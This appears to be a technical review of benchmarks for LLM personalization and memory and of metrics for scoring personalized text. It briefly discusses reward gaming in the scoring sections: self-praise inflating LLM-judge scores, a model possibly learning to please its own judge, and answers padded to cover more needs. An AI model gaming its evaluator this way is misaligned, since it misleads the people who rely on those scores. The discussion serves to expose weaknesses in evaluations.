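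A language model scores a stated preference by splitting both it and the true preference into separate requirements, about three for each true preference, and matching them, with half credit for partial matches. Precision is the share of the stated requirements that belong to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the statement covers. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49% precision and 65% recall. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the sessions from the relevant context, it reached 70% precision and 85% recall. When they gave the models the preference itself, nine of the ten wrote replies that averaged more than 8.6 out of 10 for satisfying it.

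In CUPID, models struggle mainly to work out which preference applies, even in a history far shorter than PrefEval's longest. In 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from using a preference that belonged to another context. This largely answers the complaint about irrelevant filler, though the task still involves search. The user names the context in every opening request, so a program that looked up "Dr. Chen" should find the right sessions. CUPID's prompts also tell the model to consider what the user is likely to prefer, so they don't test whether it would do so unprompted, which is the failure PrefEval exposes best.

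RealPref makes the preference itself harder to find. It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each, and users express them in four ways, from a plain statement to hints spread over several sessions. In that last form, a user might try something in one session, report back in a later one and complain about it in another after that, so no single session is enough to identify the preference. Three of each user's preferences never appear in the history. For example, a person who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want natural cleaning products, and the model has to infer that.

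RealPref's filler, however, is much the same as PrefEval's. Only two or three thousand tokens of a RealPref history concern the user, and Guo and colleagues add between 35,000 and 245,000 tokens of random sessions. The dialogues are better. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, people found RealPref's implied preferences more consistent and plausible than PrefEval's persona-driven ones in 69% of cases, and less so in 13%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they used newer models to write their dialogues.

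PERMA follows ten invented users through 808 events, in which preferences first appear and later sessions refine them. Some requests draw on several areas of a user's life. Models that could read the whole history, about 34,000 tokens, mostly handled these requests well, although Liu and colleagues had expected them to be harder. Kimi-K2.5 correctly answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions about one area and 96% of those about several, and seven of the ten models did better on the second kind. Free-text tasks were much harder. GPT-4o-mini, working from passages selected by retrieval or a memory system, satisfied a simulated user at the first attempt in 46% to 55% of single-area tasks and 20% to 33% of multi-area tasks. No stronger model took that test, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current assistants would perform. The long version of PERMA also pads the history with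 unrelated conversations, up to 128,000 tokens, which partly restores the difficulty of finding preferences among irrelevant text.

### PrefEval in 2026

The public leaderboard stops at models from 2024, and the published paper adds o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from 2025. The 2026 papers use PrefEval mostly to compare memory systems and training methods, and each runs a different version of it. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) uses multiple choice with 50 turns of filler. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) also uses multiple choice, describes the benchmark as a test of recall and sets aside a tenth of the data for testing. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* keeps the four checks on free text but makes its own training and test sets, because PrefEval has no official ones. Scores from these papers aren't comparable with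 each other or with those in the 2025 table.

It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 have solved PrefEval. The easiest setting, ten turns with a reminder, stopped separating strong models once o3 scored 100%. The default prompt is still informative. In November, *Leto* (2026), which introduces a memory system of that name, tested an agent with the full conversation in its context, including ten turns of filler. The preference was always present, and the agent followed it in 3.3% of items. When the memory system chose what to put in the context, it included the preference in 84% of items, and the agent followed it in 64% of those, or a little over half of all items. *Leto* also counts a reply as wrong if it invents a preference, so its scores may be lower than Zhao and colleagues' scoring would give.

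RealPref is the closest to a test of recent models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored well above five other models in free text, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro from April 2026, but the multiple-choice scores were close together. The two GPT-5 models' scores fell most visibly with longer histories and vaguer hints. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models' scores had less room to fall because those models seldom used the preferences unprompted. Those five models scored higher with a reminder on preferences the user had never expressed than without a reminder on preferences the user had expressed.

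*BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models apply stored preferences only where they fit, also found a gap between remembering preferences and applying them. All ten models it tested could recall every preference when asked, but their mistakes were in deciding when to use them.

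## Simulated users whose preferences change: PersonaMem

Each PrefEval item tests one preference, which normally stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues designed PersonaMem, released in April 2025, around preferences that change. They had GPT-4o invent the lives of 20 people and write their conversations with an assistant, so they know when and why each preference changed.

### From a persona to a test question

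Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who likes pizza and then discovers a gluten allergy. The job, dates and wording below are invented to show how such a user would pass through each step.

The process starts with a persona of one to three sentences, which might describe a music teacher who runs a weekend choir. It comes from PersonaHub, a large collection of machine-written character descriptions. GPT-4o adds demographic details and then writes a general life history of at least ten dated events over ten years. Half record lasting facts, such as a new job, and half record everyday ones, such as a meal.

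GPT-4o then writes a separate history for each of 15 conversation topics, including food, travel, therapy and legal advice. For each topic, the model lists 20 hobbies and is told to split them at random into ten likes and ten dislikes. The prompt specifies things that most people might enjoy, so that a dislike can plausibly become a like later. The history records the date, the preference and the reason for any change. For example, the teacher's food history might show that she liked pizza in March 2021 and had switched to gluten-free food by June 2023 because of a newly discovered allergy.

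Next, GPT-4o turns each stretch of a topic history into a chat session of 15 to 30 turns. Before writing a line that conveys an event, it has to copy the event into a side note, which the designers later remove. It then rereads the session for events it missed. When a preference changes, the designers instruct GPT-4o to bring up the reason naturally but avoid discussing the old event explicitly. The teacher might therefore mention her allergy and her interest in gluten-free food without adding that she used to order pizza, so the tested model has to connect the two sessions itself.

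Finally, the designers join the sessions into histories. Sessions on the same topic stay in order, but sessions on different topics can be interleaved in many ways, so the same sessions can appear in several histories. This lets the designers make more than 180 histories from 20 people, at a cost of about $2 per person and topic. They also add some short exchanges about general knowledge or programming that reveal no preferences.

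Histories of 10, 20 and 60 sessions contain about 32,000, 128,000 and 1 million tokens, respectively. At the average session length of the shortest version, 60 sessions would total only about 190,000 tokens, so the longest histories must have much longer sessions or a lot more filler.

The test question opens a new session. For example, the teacher might ask where to eat after Friday's rehearsal. The model sees her history up to that point, along with her name, age, gender identity, race and occupation. A pizzeria would be a good suggestion in 2022 but not in 2024.

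### Seven types of query

The table shows the seven types of query and the mean score of the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested on histories of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Query type | What the right option does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Revisit reasons for a change | Recalls why the user's preference changed | 72% |
| Track full preference evolution | Recounts the whole sequence of changes | 62% |
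| Recall shared facts | Uses an event or activity the user mentioned | 46% |
| Acknowledge latest preference | Reflects what the user prefers now | 43% |
| Recommend in line with preferences | Suggests something that fits current tastes | 43% |
| Generalize to new scenarios | Applies the reason for a change elsewhere | 36% |
| Suggest new ideas | Offers something absent from the history | 18% |

Generalizing to new situations takes the most inference. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a user likes a yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule and later says they have had no time to cook. The correct option suggests a weekly delivery of boxed meals.

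Several of these types reward a reply for showing what the model remembers about the user, which isn't always what a user would want. In an example of the tracking type, the user says they are thinking about a cooking class, and the correct option reminds them that they used to dislike cooking classes. By contrast, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark led by the same researcher, counts a reply as a failure if it announces knowledge of the user with a phrase such as "I know you like X".

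### Right and wrong options

GPT-4o writes the right option from the user's recorded preferences at that date. The three wrong options are reasonable replies on their own but overlook or contradict the persona. For the teacher, the right option might be a Vietnamese restaurant with rice noodles. The wrong ones might be a new pizzeria that fits her old preference, a café unsuitable for her allergy, and a steakhouse, if her history shows she dislikes steak.

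Jiang and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the history. This addresses the weakness in RealPref, where a model could often pick the right answer just by comparing the four options.

A model that ignores the history picks the option that sounds best. The filter has removed questions where that option was right, so such a model could score well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Jiang and colleagues report only the random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much a model that scores 30% has used the history.

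Three volunteers from the researchers' institutions checked 90 questions. By majority vote, they judged 97.8% of the questions well formed, 95.6% relevant to the persona and conversation, and 97.8% of the marked answers correct. They considered the marked answer better than all three alternatives in 90% of cases, so a careful reader might prefer a different option in perhaps one question in ten. The volunteers agreed only moderately on that last judgment, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.88 or more on the others.

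All 90 questions came from a single persona so that the volunteers wouldn't have to learn about several people. The check therefore provides little evidence about the other 19 personas. The volunteers also saw only the conversation behind each question, so they couldn't have noticed if something the user said elsewhere in the history made another option right.

At least one published question seems to be faulty. *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces an item from the 128,000-token version in which a user mentions a yoga retreat. Options (b) and (c) are identical, but only (b) counts as correct, so a model that knew the user perfectly would still have an even chance of getting it wrong. One example doesn't show how common such errors are.

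### Scoring replies by their probability

A real assistant never sees four candidate replies. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which they call the generative setting, in which the model sees one option at a time. For each option $i$, they calculate a score $s_i$ for how likely the model would be to write it, given the history $H$ and the query $q$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P\big(w_{i,t} \mid H, q, w_{i,1:t-1}\big).$$

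Here $w_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the option, $w_{i,1:t-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $T_i$ is the option's length in tokens. The highest-scoring option counts as the model's answer.

Dividing by $T_i$ avoids penalizing replies for being long. Suppose one option has 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6. The sums of the natural logarithms are about −6.9 and −10.2, which would favour the shorter option, but the averages are about −0.69 and −0.51, which favour the longer one.

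The calculation needs token probabilities that most companies don't release, so Jiang and colleagues ran it only on three open models, with the 32,000-token histories. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46%, and 41% when it chose among lettered options. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B also scored 46%, so I doubt the measure captures much of what a more capable model can do. Despite the setting's name, the model doesn't write anything, so it could give the right option the highest probability and still write a worse reply of its own.

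### The 2025 results

The best models in the original tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, each scored 52% on histories of up to 128,000 tokens. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better, with o1 at 50% and o4-mini at 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last at 26%. On histories of about a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52% to 45% and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 43% to 28%.

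Models did much better at recounting how a preference had changed than at acting on the latest preference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through all the changes helps a model reason about them. The wording of the answer options may also help, since an option that describes a sequence of changes contains several details that the model can check against the history.

The 18% average for new ideas is below chance, so something about the wrong options must have led the models to pick them. Only two of the 15 models scored above 25%. In most other question types, the right option reflects the user's past, but here it has to suggest something the user has never mentioned. A model that tends to pick options with familiar details would therefore choose wrongly. The prompt used to write the questions may also have contributed. The one printed in the paper's appendix for this type is identical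 to the one for acknowledging the latest preference, and doesn't tell GPT-4o that the suggestion has to be new. This may be only an error in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, some of the "right" answers may not be new ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also report that models use information in the middle of the history less well than information near either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". The mean score fell from 74% when the relevant preference came up one session before the query to 46% at two sessions and 35% at ten.

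The evidence for an advantage at the beginning is weaker. The mean rose to 60% at 17 sessions but fell to 37% at 20, about the same as in the middle. All 15 models improved between 16 and 17 sessions, which suggests the questions at 17 happened to be easier. In the generative test on shorter histories, the mean fell steadily from 81% at one session to 25% at seven, with no recovery for the earliest sessions. The million-token results are mixed, with a low of 29% in the middle and scores of 38% to 45% at the greatest distances.

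### Scores from 2026

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports scores of 69.75% for GPT-5-mini and 60.5% for GPT-OSS-120B when the models read the whole history. The paper calls the benchmark PersonaMem v2, but it uses 589 questions, the same number that *PersonaVLM* (2026) gives for the 32,000-token version of the original PersonaMem. GPT-5-mini's score is not directly comparable with the 52% from 2025, which came from longer histories and multiple-choice questions, whereas these histories average only about 23,000 tokens and an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference answer.

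*MemOnce* (2026), a November paper on a new memory design, used the longer versions. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 43.5% at 128,000 tokens when it read everything, about the average for the 15 models of 2025, and 33.6% at a million tokens. With the paper's memory design, it scored 53.6% and 48.0%. The longest version can still be too hard for a recent small model. The even smaller Qwen3.5-2B fell from 45.0% to 23.6% when it read everything.

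*All-in-One Memory* (2026) reports 69.2% for its own system, the highest overall score reported for a memory system. However, its table has only five categories and leaves out new ideas, the category on which models scored lowest, and the overall score appears to exclude it too. The same table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% overall, while Jiang and colleagues reported 26%, even though four of the model's five category scores are the same in both papers.

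None of these papers tests a leading model from late 2026 on the original PersonaMem, so their results don't show how close the benchmark is to being solved.

### How much 20 people can show

PersonaMem has about 6,000 questions, or roughly 300 per persona. A model's results on questions about the same persona are unlikely to be independent, because many of them depend on how clearly GPT-4o expressed that persona's preferences. If GPT-4o muddled a persona's history, for example, many of the questions about that persona would be hard.

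Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. With $N$ questions, $m$ per person and a correlation $\rho$ between answers about the same person, the effective number of independent questions is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation were 0.05 (an assumed value, since Jiang and colleagues don't report one), the denominator would be $1 + 299 \times 0.05 = 15.95$, and the 6,000 questions would carry about as much information as 376 independent ones. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 1.3 percentage points to about 5.

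Writing more questions about the same people would hardly help. At this correlation, 20 people provide at most as much information as $20/0.05 = 400$ independent questions, however many questions each person has, and only adding people would raise that limit.

The wider margin applies to how well a model would do with new users of the same kind. A comparison between two models on the same questions can be more precise, because a muddled history tends to lower both models' scores. Even so, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference, especially across papers that use different subsets. *PersonaVLM*, for example, uses only ten simulated people, half of those in the 128,000-token version.

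Training on PersonaMem makes the shortage of simulated users worse. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) trains its memory system on 423 instances drawn from 70% of the 32,000-token version. If the split is by user, only about six users remain for testing. If it is by question, the system may be tested on users it already saw in training.

### PersonaMem-v2: preferences revealed in passing

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) raised the number of simulated people to 1,000 and made most of their preferences implicit. Simulated users in the first version often tell the assistant what they like, whereas those in the second mostly treat it as a tool. For example, they might ask it to polish an email that happens to mention what they eat. The assistant must help with the email and also learn something about the person.

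Each preference becomes a conversation of two to six turns. The dataset contains more than 20,000 preferences across tasks such as writing, translation, medical questions and questions about photos. Some preferences change over time. Some messages concern another person or contain private details such as a phone number, and some users ask the assistant to forget what it has learned.

The researchers also gave the simulated users preferences that fit a stereotype of them, contradict one, or do neither, and labeled each preference accordingly. To check the labels, they showed GPT-5 the preference alone, had it infer what sort of person would hold it, and compared that guess with the actual persona.

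GPT-5 also wrote the questions. Filters removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without the history, questions whose marked answer didn't reflect the user's preference, and questions with a wrong option that reflected it. About 30% of the questions passed. The final set has 5,000 questions for testing, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation.

If the questions are spread evenly, each person has about 25, and the test set covers about 200 people. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.05, those 5,000 questions would be equivalent to about 2,270 independent ones. That is six times the equivalent number for the first version, which had 6,000 questions.

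The tested OpenAI models did poorly. The paper's abstract reports a range of 37% to 48%, while its results section reports 40% to 55% for GPT-5 models. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on free text, where three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged the responses. The table shows averages across all the tested models.

| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype | 48.9% |
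| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Contradicts a stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% |
| Belongs to someone else | 17.5% |

The 16-point gap between preferences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict one suggests that the models partly judge people by their group. This could do real harm, because the users whose tastes are least typical of their group benefit most from an assistant that pays attention to them. The 17.5% score reflects a different mistake. If a user asks for help translating a friend's message about loving sushi, a model may conclude that the user loves sushi. The average for changing preferences varied by about 10 points either way, so the gap between it and the average for stable preferences is much less certain.

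Shortening the histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the evidence rather than handling a long history. Models with strong reasoning, such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, scored highest, though reasoning models had no advantage in the first version.

The conclusion is plausible for this dataset, but the length test was easy. The extra 96,000 tokens are conversations about debugging code and solving maths problems, which a model can readily tell apart from emails and questions about food. PrefEval's filler has the same weakness. A longer record of the user's own affairs could be much harder to handle.

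### Training on the simulated users

Jiang and colleagues then used the training questions to improve Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on example answers for 300 steps, then trained it for about 500 more with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In their setup, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. Four-fifths of the questions were multiple choice, so a program could check the answers directly. For the rest, three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged whether the reply reflected the user's preference. The training and test sets had no users in common.

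The trained Qwen3-4B scored 53.8% in multiple choice and 56.0% in free text, ahead of GPT-5-Chat on both. This shows that a small model can be trained to do this task, though not that Qwen3-4B is better at personalization than GPT-5 in general. Qwen was trained on 18,000 questions from the same pipeline, while GPT-5 was not, and the filters had removed the questions that GPT-5 could answer by guessing. In free text, copies of the same judge model scored Qwen's answers in both training and evaluation, so Qwen may have partly learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly.

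Compared with a model trained on both multiple choice and free text, one trained only on multiple choice did 13.1% worse in free text. One trained only on free text did 18.2% worse in multiple choice and 3.7% worse even in free text. Jiang and colleagues suspect that LLM judges give a less stable reward than an answer key. Scores in the two formats were correlated across the untrained models, but a gain from training on multiple choice evidently need not carry over to the replies a user would see.

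A second version of Qwen3-4B learned to keep a written summary of the user, limited to 2,048 tokens. The program divides the history into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_T$ of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model $f_\theta$ rewrites its memory $M$, and at the end it answers the query $q$ from the memory alone:

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q).$$

The model writes the memory without access to the query, so it has to predict which facts will matter. If the music teacher mentions her allergy in the second chunk, that fact has to stay in the memory through every later rewrite to affect the final answer. Training also applies the final answer's reward to each earlier rewrite, so the model learns to keep facts that turn out to be useful.

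This version scored 55.2% in multiple choice and 60.7% in free text, the best results in the paper. It answers from about 2,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so the paper claims a 16-fold saving. The model still has to read the whole history once to write the memory, so the saving builds up only when a user asks many questions. The memory is ordinary text, so a user could read it and correct mistakes. One sample records that the user enjoys photography in shaded parks and avoids grassy areas because of a pollen allergy.

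Newer models may have become better at following changes in users' preferences. PersonaMem-v3 builds its 200 simulated users from records of real social media activity. Some of its questions are asked after a preference has changed or a temporary interest has ended. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on these questions when it read the user's full history, and 79.7% when it used a written memory of a few thousand tokens. No system scored above 53.7% on the whole benchmark, which also covers tasks such as ranking posts and deciding when to interrupt the user. The questions and scoring differ from those of both earlier versions, so the higher scores on preference changes may partly reflect an easier test.

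## How personalized free text is scored

Free text is harder to score than answers to a multiple-choice test such as PersonaMem, because a model can word a headline, an email or a piece of advice in many ways. LaMP and LongLaMP score such text by counting the words it shares with what the user wrote. Many later benchmarks have a language model grade it instead. The choice of measure matters because two measures can rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

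### Counting shared words

LaMP's writing tasks use ROUGE, and LongLaMP adds METEOR. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced the first measure in 2004 to grade machine-written summaries. Suppose the target $y$ and the output $\hat{y}$ have $m$ words in common, counting repeats. Recall $R$ is the share of the target's words that appear in the output, and precision $P$ is the share of the output's words that appear in the target. The F1 score combines them:

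$$R = \frac{m}{|y|}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{|\hat{y}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|y| + |\hat{y}|},$$

where $|y|$ and $|\hat{y}|$ are the lengths in words. Lin defined ROUGE-1 as recall alone, which a model could raise just by writing more. Common software now reports F1 as well.

ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. In Lin's example, the target is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words, so both have a ROUGE-1 of 0.75. The first also has a ROUGE-L of 0.75, but the second, which reverses the meaning, has a ROUGE-L of 0.5.

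Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed their measure for machine translation. It also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers". Recall counts for much more than precision, and scattered matches lower the score:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right).$$

Here $c$ is the number of unbroken runs that the matched words form. If the matched words form one long run, the penalty is close to zero. If no two matches are adjacent, the score is halved.

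An invented example shows how these measures can miss a person's style. A reviewer writes in short, deadpan sentences and always ends with some consolation. Her own review of a kettle, used as the target, is "The kettle works. The lid does not. Tea remains possible." One model imitates her style and writes, "Boils water. Lid sticks. I still get my tea." Another writes, "The kettle works well, but the lid does not close properly."

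The target has ten words. The first output has nine, of which only "lid" and "tea" match, so its ROUGE-1 is $2 \times 2 / (10 + 9) = 0.21$. The second has eleven words and seven matches ("the" twice, "kettle", "works", "lid", "does" and "not"), so it scores $2 \times 7 / (10 + 11) = 0.67$.

| Output | Matches | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In her style | 2 of 9 words | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
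| Bland | 7 of 11 words | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The bland review wins on all three measures. METEOR widens the gap, because the two matches in the first output stand alone.

### The assumption of one acceptable text

Scoring this way means counting the user's original text as the only text they would have accepted. The kettle reviewer might have been happy to post the first output, but that would not raise its score.

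Lin recommended comparing each generated summary with several references, because more than one summary can be good. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on sentences with four reference translations each. LaMP and LongLaMP have only one target per item, since people rarely write the same email or review twice. Adding other people's versions wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show what the user would write.

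ROUGE scores may be more reliable when averaged over thousands of items than when read individually. Translation results for another metric, METEOR, support this. In Banerjee and Lavie's Chinese-to-English comparisons, METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.964 for whole systems but only 0.331 for individual sentences.

But averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. If a model consistently phrases things differently from the user, it loses marks on every item, however good the text is. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) reports a pattern that this may explain. With four retrieved profile items in the prompt, Qwen models scored lower on LaMP's paper-title task as they got larger, from a ROUGE-1 of 0.455 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.304 at 32 billion. On product ratings, where the target is a number, the largest model did better than the smallest, with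 an average error of 0.355 stars against 0.525. So the larger model could apparently use the request and profile well. It may have written longer or more elaborate titles than the researchers gave their own papers, though the scores alone can't show whether those titles were worse.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can recognize that "boils water" and "the kettle works" make the same point, but its verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the outputs. In *ExPerT*, Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) tested Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, by asking it to pick the better of two personalized texts, then swapping their order and asking again. Its verdict changed in 88% of cases. Random choices would have changed in only half, so Gemma's verdicts depended mostly on the position of the texts rather than their content.

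Scoring one output at a time avoids the ordering problem, but self-praise in the output can still raise its score. Adding a sentence calling the output "the best answer possible" raised Gemma's scores on LongLaMP tasks by 12.9% on average.

The effect of self-praise also depends on how researchers read the judge's score. Two existing judging methods, GEMBA and G-Eval, used the same model and prompt in these tests. GEMBA takes the score the judge outputs, while G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Self-praise raised GEMBA's scores by up to 24.3% but had little effect on G-Eval's.

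ExPerT scores an output through many small judgments instead of one overall judgment. A language model first splits both the output and the user's own text into aspects, the separate points each text makes, and copies the sentences that support each point as evidence. It then matches each aspect with the closest one in the other text, if it finds a match. For each matched pair, it judges whether the evidence agrees in content and whether it agrees in writing style. In the version that worked best, a pair scores 1 if both agree, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

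Let $A_y$ and $A_{\hat{y}}$ be the sets of aspects in the target and the output, and let $v(a)$ be the score of aspect $a$'s matched pair, or 0 if it has no match. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} v(a), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|A_{\hat{y}}|}\sum_{a \in A_{\hat{y}}} v(a), \qquad \text{ExPerT} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall falls when the output leaves out one of the user's points, and precision falls when it adds points the user didn't make.

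In the kettle example, a judge might find three aspects in the target: the kettle heats water, the lid is faulty, and the reviewer can still have tea. The output in her style matches all three in content and style, so it would score 1. The bland output matches two in content but not in style, so its recall would be $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.33$, its precision $(0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5$, and its final score 0.4. These scores reverse the ROUGE ranking, provided the judge gets each decision right.

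Salemi and colleagues tested which measures people agree with, using 100 pairs of outputs from three LongLaMP tasks. Three annotators compared each pair with the user's own text and chose the output closer to it in content and style.

| Measure | Agreement with the annotators' majority |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 47% |
| BLEU, another word-overlap measure | 47% |
| ROUGE-L | 50% |
| BERTScore, which compares learned vectors for words | 59% |
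| GEMBA | 69% |
| G-Eval | 69% |
| ExPerT | 74% |

ROUGE-L did no better than chance here, but this probably understates its usual accuracy. The researchers included only pairs on which at least one measure disagreed with the others, which left out the easy cases. ExPerT beat the plain judges by only five pairs out of 100, and each figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Content mattered more than style for ExPerT's agreement with people. ExPerT matched people in 71% of cases when it used only the content question and 62% when it used only the style question. Agreement also depended on the model ExPerT ran on, reaching 74% with both Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o but 64% with GPT-4o-mini.

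Salemi and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the profiles with those of other users, and ExPerT's average score fell linearly. They take this as evidence that the measure is sensitive to personalization. However, the useful finding is only that outputs based on another user's profile scored lower on average, because mixing two groups with different average scores in changing proportions always produces a linear trend.

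ExPerT lowered the scores of outputs containing self-praise by as much as 43.2%. This protects against cheating, but the penalty seems large for one sentence.

The annotators had not written the target texts and were told to judge similarity to them. Their agreement shows that ExPerT measures similarity better than word counts do, but not that the user wants similarity. A good email that makes different points from the original would still score badly.

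### Scoring by needs covered: LaMP-QA

In LaMP-QA, a judge grades each answer without a target text, based on the needs that the asker expressed in the hidden description of a forum post. Salemi and Zamani took the posts from SE-PQA, the Stack Exchange dataset. The earlier posts in the profile include their descriptions.

Gemini 1.5 Pro removed test questions whose descriptions were too vague and listed the needs expressed in the rest. For each need, it had to quote the passage that showed it and explain why the need mattered. Annotators checked the lists for 100 questions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average.

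The test set has 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Profiles average 112 to 159 earlier posts, depending on the category.

One of the published examples comes from a parent in India who asks how to introduce English to a toddler "later than planned". The description explains that the family already speaks two other languages at home and that the pandemic has closed the daycare that was going to teach him English. The list has seven needs:

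- the two languages at home
- the missed daycare
- the fear that the boy will feel left out at playschool
- the parent's current efforts, which amount to at most two hours a day in English
- better ways to introduce the language
- whether 21 months is too late for a third language
- the family's surroundings, a city where neighbours and schools use English

An LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, grades the answer on each need separately. It gives 0 if the answer doesn't cover the need, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it covers it very well. With $n$ needs and grades $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score is

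$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i}{2}.$$

A sensible general answer might earn 2 points for teaching methods, 2 for the question of age and 1 for the fear of being left out, for a score of $5/14 = 0.36$. If the parent had written earlier posts about living in India and raising a bilingual child, a model that used them might gain 2 points for the home languages and 1 for the surroundings, raising the score to $8/14 = 0.57$. But it would be unlikely to infer that the family practises English in the park. Such details put a perfect score out of reach for many questions, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that an answer is half as good as it could be.

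Salemi and Zamani tested three models in four conditions. In two of them, the prompt included ten posts retrieved from a profile, either the asker's or that of another user chosen at random. In the last condition, a second model, the planner, predicted a list of needs from the question and the asker's retrieved posts. The answering model then received this list along with the posts.

| Model | No profile | Random user's posts | Asker's posts | Asker's posts and planner |
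|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to 39%" from the personal context, which is the result for Gemma with the planner. Without a planner, adding the asker's posts raised Gemma's score by 22%, Qwen's by 3% and GPT-4o-mini's by less than 1%. On lifestyle and personal development, where advice would seem to depend most on the person, the posts slightly lowered Qwen's and GPT-4o-mini's scores.

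The planner's contribution is hard to interpret. Salemi and Zamani trained it on the lists of needs for thousands of other questions, so it could have learned what people who ask about toddlers or job applications usually want to know. That would improve the answers without any personalization. The profile still seems to account for some of the gain, since scores rose as the planner system received more of the asker's posts, from zero to ten.

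To check the grading, two annotators read the description behind each of 100 questions and chose the better of two answers. Scoring each need separately matched the annotators' choice in 73% of cases, compared with 58% when the judge gave one overall score. Having the judge compare the two answers directly was unreliable, because swapping their order changed its choice in 78% of cases.

The size of the judge model strongly affects the scores. A Qwen judge with 0.5 billion parameters gave an average score of 0.94 and agreed with people in 48% of cases, while the 32-billion-parameter version gave an average of 0.44 and agreed in 73%. Scores from papers that use different judges are therefore not comparable.

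The grader is instructed to check whether an answer covers a need, but not to check separately that the advice is correct. The formula also doesn't penalize length, so an answer can score higher by mentioning every concern a parent might have. This is a bigger worry when developers train on the score. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs all its experiments on LaMP-QA, and one of the methods it compares uses the needs score as part of the training reward. That method penalizes overlong reasoning about the user's intent, but this alone would not stop the answer from getting longer.

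CoPA instead grades answers against the six general factors mentioned earlier, and Su and colleagues built 1,985 user profiles for it.

### Whether the text sounds like the user

Scores based on covered needs or shared words cannot establish that a draft sounds like a particular person. Forensic linguists and computer scientists have long studied a closely related problem called authorship verification, which is deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) applied an authorship verification tool to personalized text and compared it with two other measures of style.

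The tool, LUAR, is a model trained on millions of Reddit posts to turn texts into vectors, so that texts by the same author lie close together. Sawant first tested it on real blog posts. LUAR rated a same-author pair as more similar than a different-author pair 96% of the time when each side of the comparison had five posts, and 76% of the time when each side had one.

Sawant then had Qwen 3 32B write five posts for each of 50 bloggers from neutral summaries of their real posts. The model wrote each post four times, for a total of 1,000 texts: once from the summary alone, once with five samples of the blogger's writing, once with a written description of the blogger's style, and once with samples from both the blogger and other people for contrast.

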